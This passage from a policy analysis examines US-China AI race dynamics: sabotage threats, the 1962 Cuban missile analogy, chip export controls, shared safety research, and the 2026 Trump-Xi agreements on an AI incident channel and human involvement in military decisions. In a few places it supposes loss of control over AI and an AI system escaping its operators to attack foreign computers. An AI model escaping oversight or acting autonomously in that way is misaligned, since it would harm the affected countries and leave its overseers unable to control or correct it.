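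Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a rival's AI program, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. They allow that a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively, and compare this to the risk the United States took over Cuba in 1962.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last forever. They hope the threat of sabotage will give states a reason to accept inspections, which would make a moratorium easier to check. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site is obeying the rules. The threat could get governments to negotiate, but they would still need terms the weaker one could accept.

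Rendall and colleagues would rather avoid the race because the United States could lose, the race could provoke a nuclear war, or everyone could lose control of AI. They recommend that the United States and China do safety research together and that each share what it learns, as the United States once told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The country in the lead could share its findings without trusting its rival.

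Sharing safety research could make the gamble more attractive. When the chance of losing control falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, the gamble's value rises from 7.5 to 9.5, but the expected harm to everyone else drops from 50 to 10. If a losing state is going to gamble anyway, sharing the research is probably the most useful thing a rival can do, provided that it makes the system safer and doesn't just reassure officials.

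They also question whether any country has been cornered yet. They see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they think American companies and officials have done most to spread the idea of a race. But Roussel and colleagues report that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. One company's plan isn't national policy, though China's leaders may have reasons not to publicize their own plans.

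### What 1962 had that an AI race may lack

Robert Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey is the obvious model for a private deal between today's AI powers, but it depended on conditions that may not hold for AI.

The concession was easy to see because crews took the missiles in Turkey apart and drove them away. A government can also show that it has closed a data center or moved chips, but it can keep copies of the AI systems that ran on them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what a system can do are often badly wrong. A concession on chips therefore fits the analogy better than a promise about software, though better algorithms will gradually let people do more with fewer chips.

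Khrushchev also risked little by waiting, because the balance of power changed little in the almost six months that the Jupiters stayed in Turkey after the promise. In Gan's scenario, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating AI programming to surpassing human scientists in every field, and makes half of that progress in the last three months. A state that agreed to wait six months for a concession could find that the balance had changed completely before it received it. This problem is smaller if progress is slower.

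Finally, Kennedy had reasons to keep his word. The Soviet Union could expose him, and it had nuclear weapons whatever he did. A state with overwhelming AI might not have to worry about exposure or retaliation, which was Patell and Guest's concern. But Rendall and colleagues also cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. If he is right, the loser of an AI race would keep its nuclear deterrent, and losing would be much more bearable than talk of a decisive advantage implies. Convincing worried governments of this might do more good than many of the proposed guarantees.

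The losing state would therefore need to receive its way out in installments, while it could still object. Japan in 1941 is a closer analogy here than Khrushchev in 1962, because Japan's leaders believed that each month of waiting weakened them.

### Chip controls as restraint and as a corner

The United States restricts the advanced chips that China can buy for AI, which on one reading makes restraint possible. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's research or its access to the leader's ideas lengthens the time the follower needs to catch up, which gives the leader more room to pause safely. Hendrycks and colleagues also see a shared interest in knowing where chips are. They compare chips to enriched uranium and want China to guard its supply so that terrorists can't get them.

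Chinese leaders may see the same policy as an attempt to keep China permanently behind. A longer catch-up time reassures Washington but would worry a Chinese planner. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, widening the gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, so chip controls could give the United States the confidence to stop but also give China a reason to continue.

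China is in a much better position than Japan was under the oil embargo of 1941. It can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. A country that turns down part of what it could buy isn't yet desperate, though it may simply have decided not to depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

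Washington has also changed direction on chip export controls. Rendall and colleagues cite its repeated loosening of them, including permission to sell the H200, as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and limited Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. Chinese officials could reasonably read the earlier sales as a concession, a commercial decision or a pause between restrictions.

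Neither reading settles whether the controls are wise. They do more to restrain a race if American companies slow down along with China, and more to corner China if those companies use the extra time to extend their lead. For the controls to be part of an off-ramp, Washington would also have to say what China could do to get them lifted.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two meetings that autumn. In Washington in September, Xi called for keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). By the end of the three-day visit, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts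 thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

An incident channel wouldn't do much about a deliberate gamble, but it would be useful if an AI system escaped its operators and attacked computers in the other country. The government responsible could explain what had happened before the other government mistook the attack for an act of war.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) He said that competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

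This understanding directly addresses the danger that a losing state will hand military power to a system it does not trust. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that a general studies each strike or that a tired officer approves a list. The promise is also easiest to keep in peacetime. A government that was losing a war and believed its officers were too slow would have the strongest reason to break the promise and the best chance of hiding the breach.

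Neither meeting produced a limit on how fast either country develops AI, a plan for sharing its benefits, a guarantee for whichever country falls behind, or terms for lifting the chip controls. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, made a separate promise on 29 September in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Each company in his model of competition therefore still has the same reason to hurry.

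Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle import duties and the future of their tariff truce.
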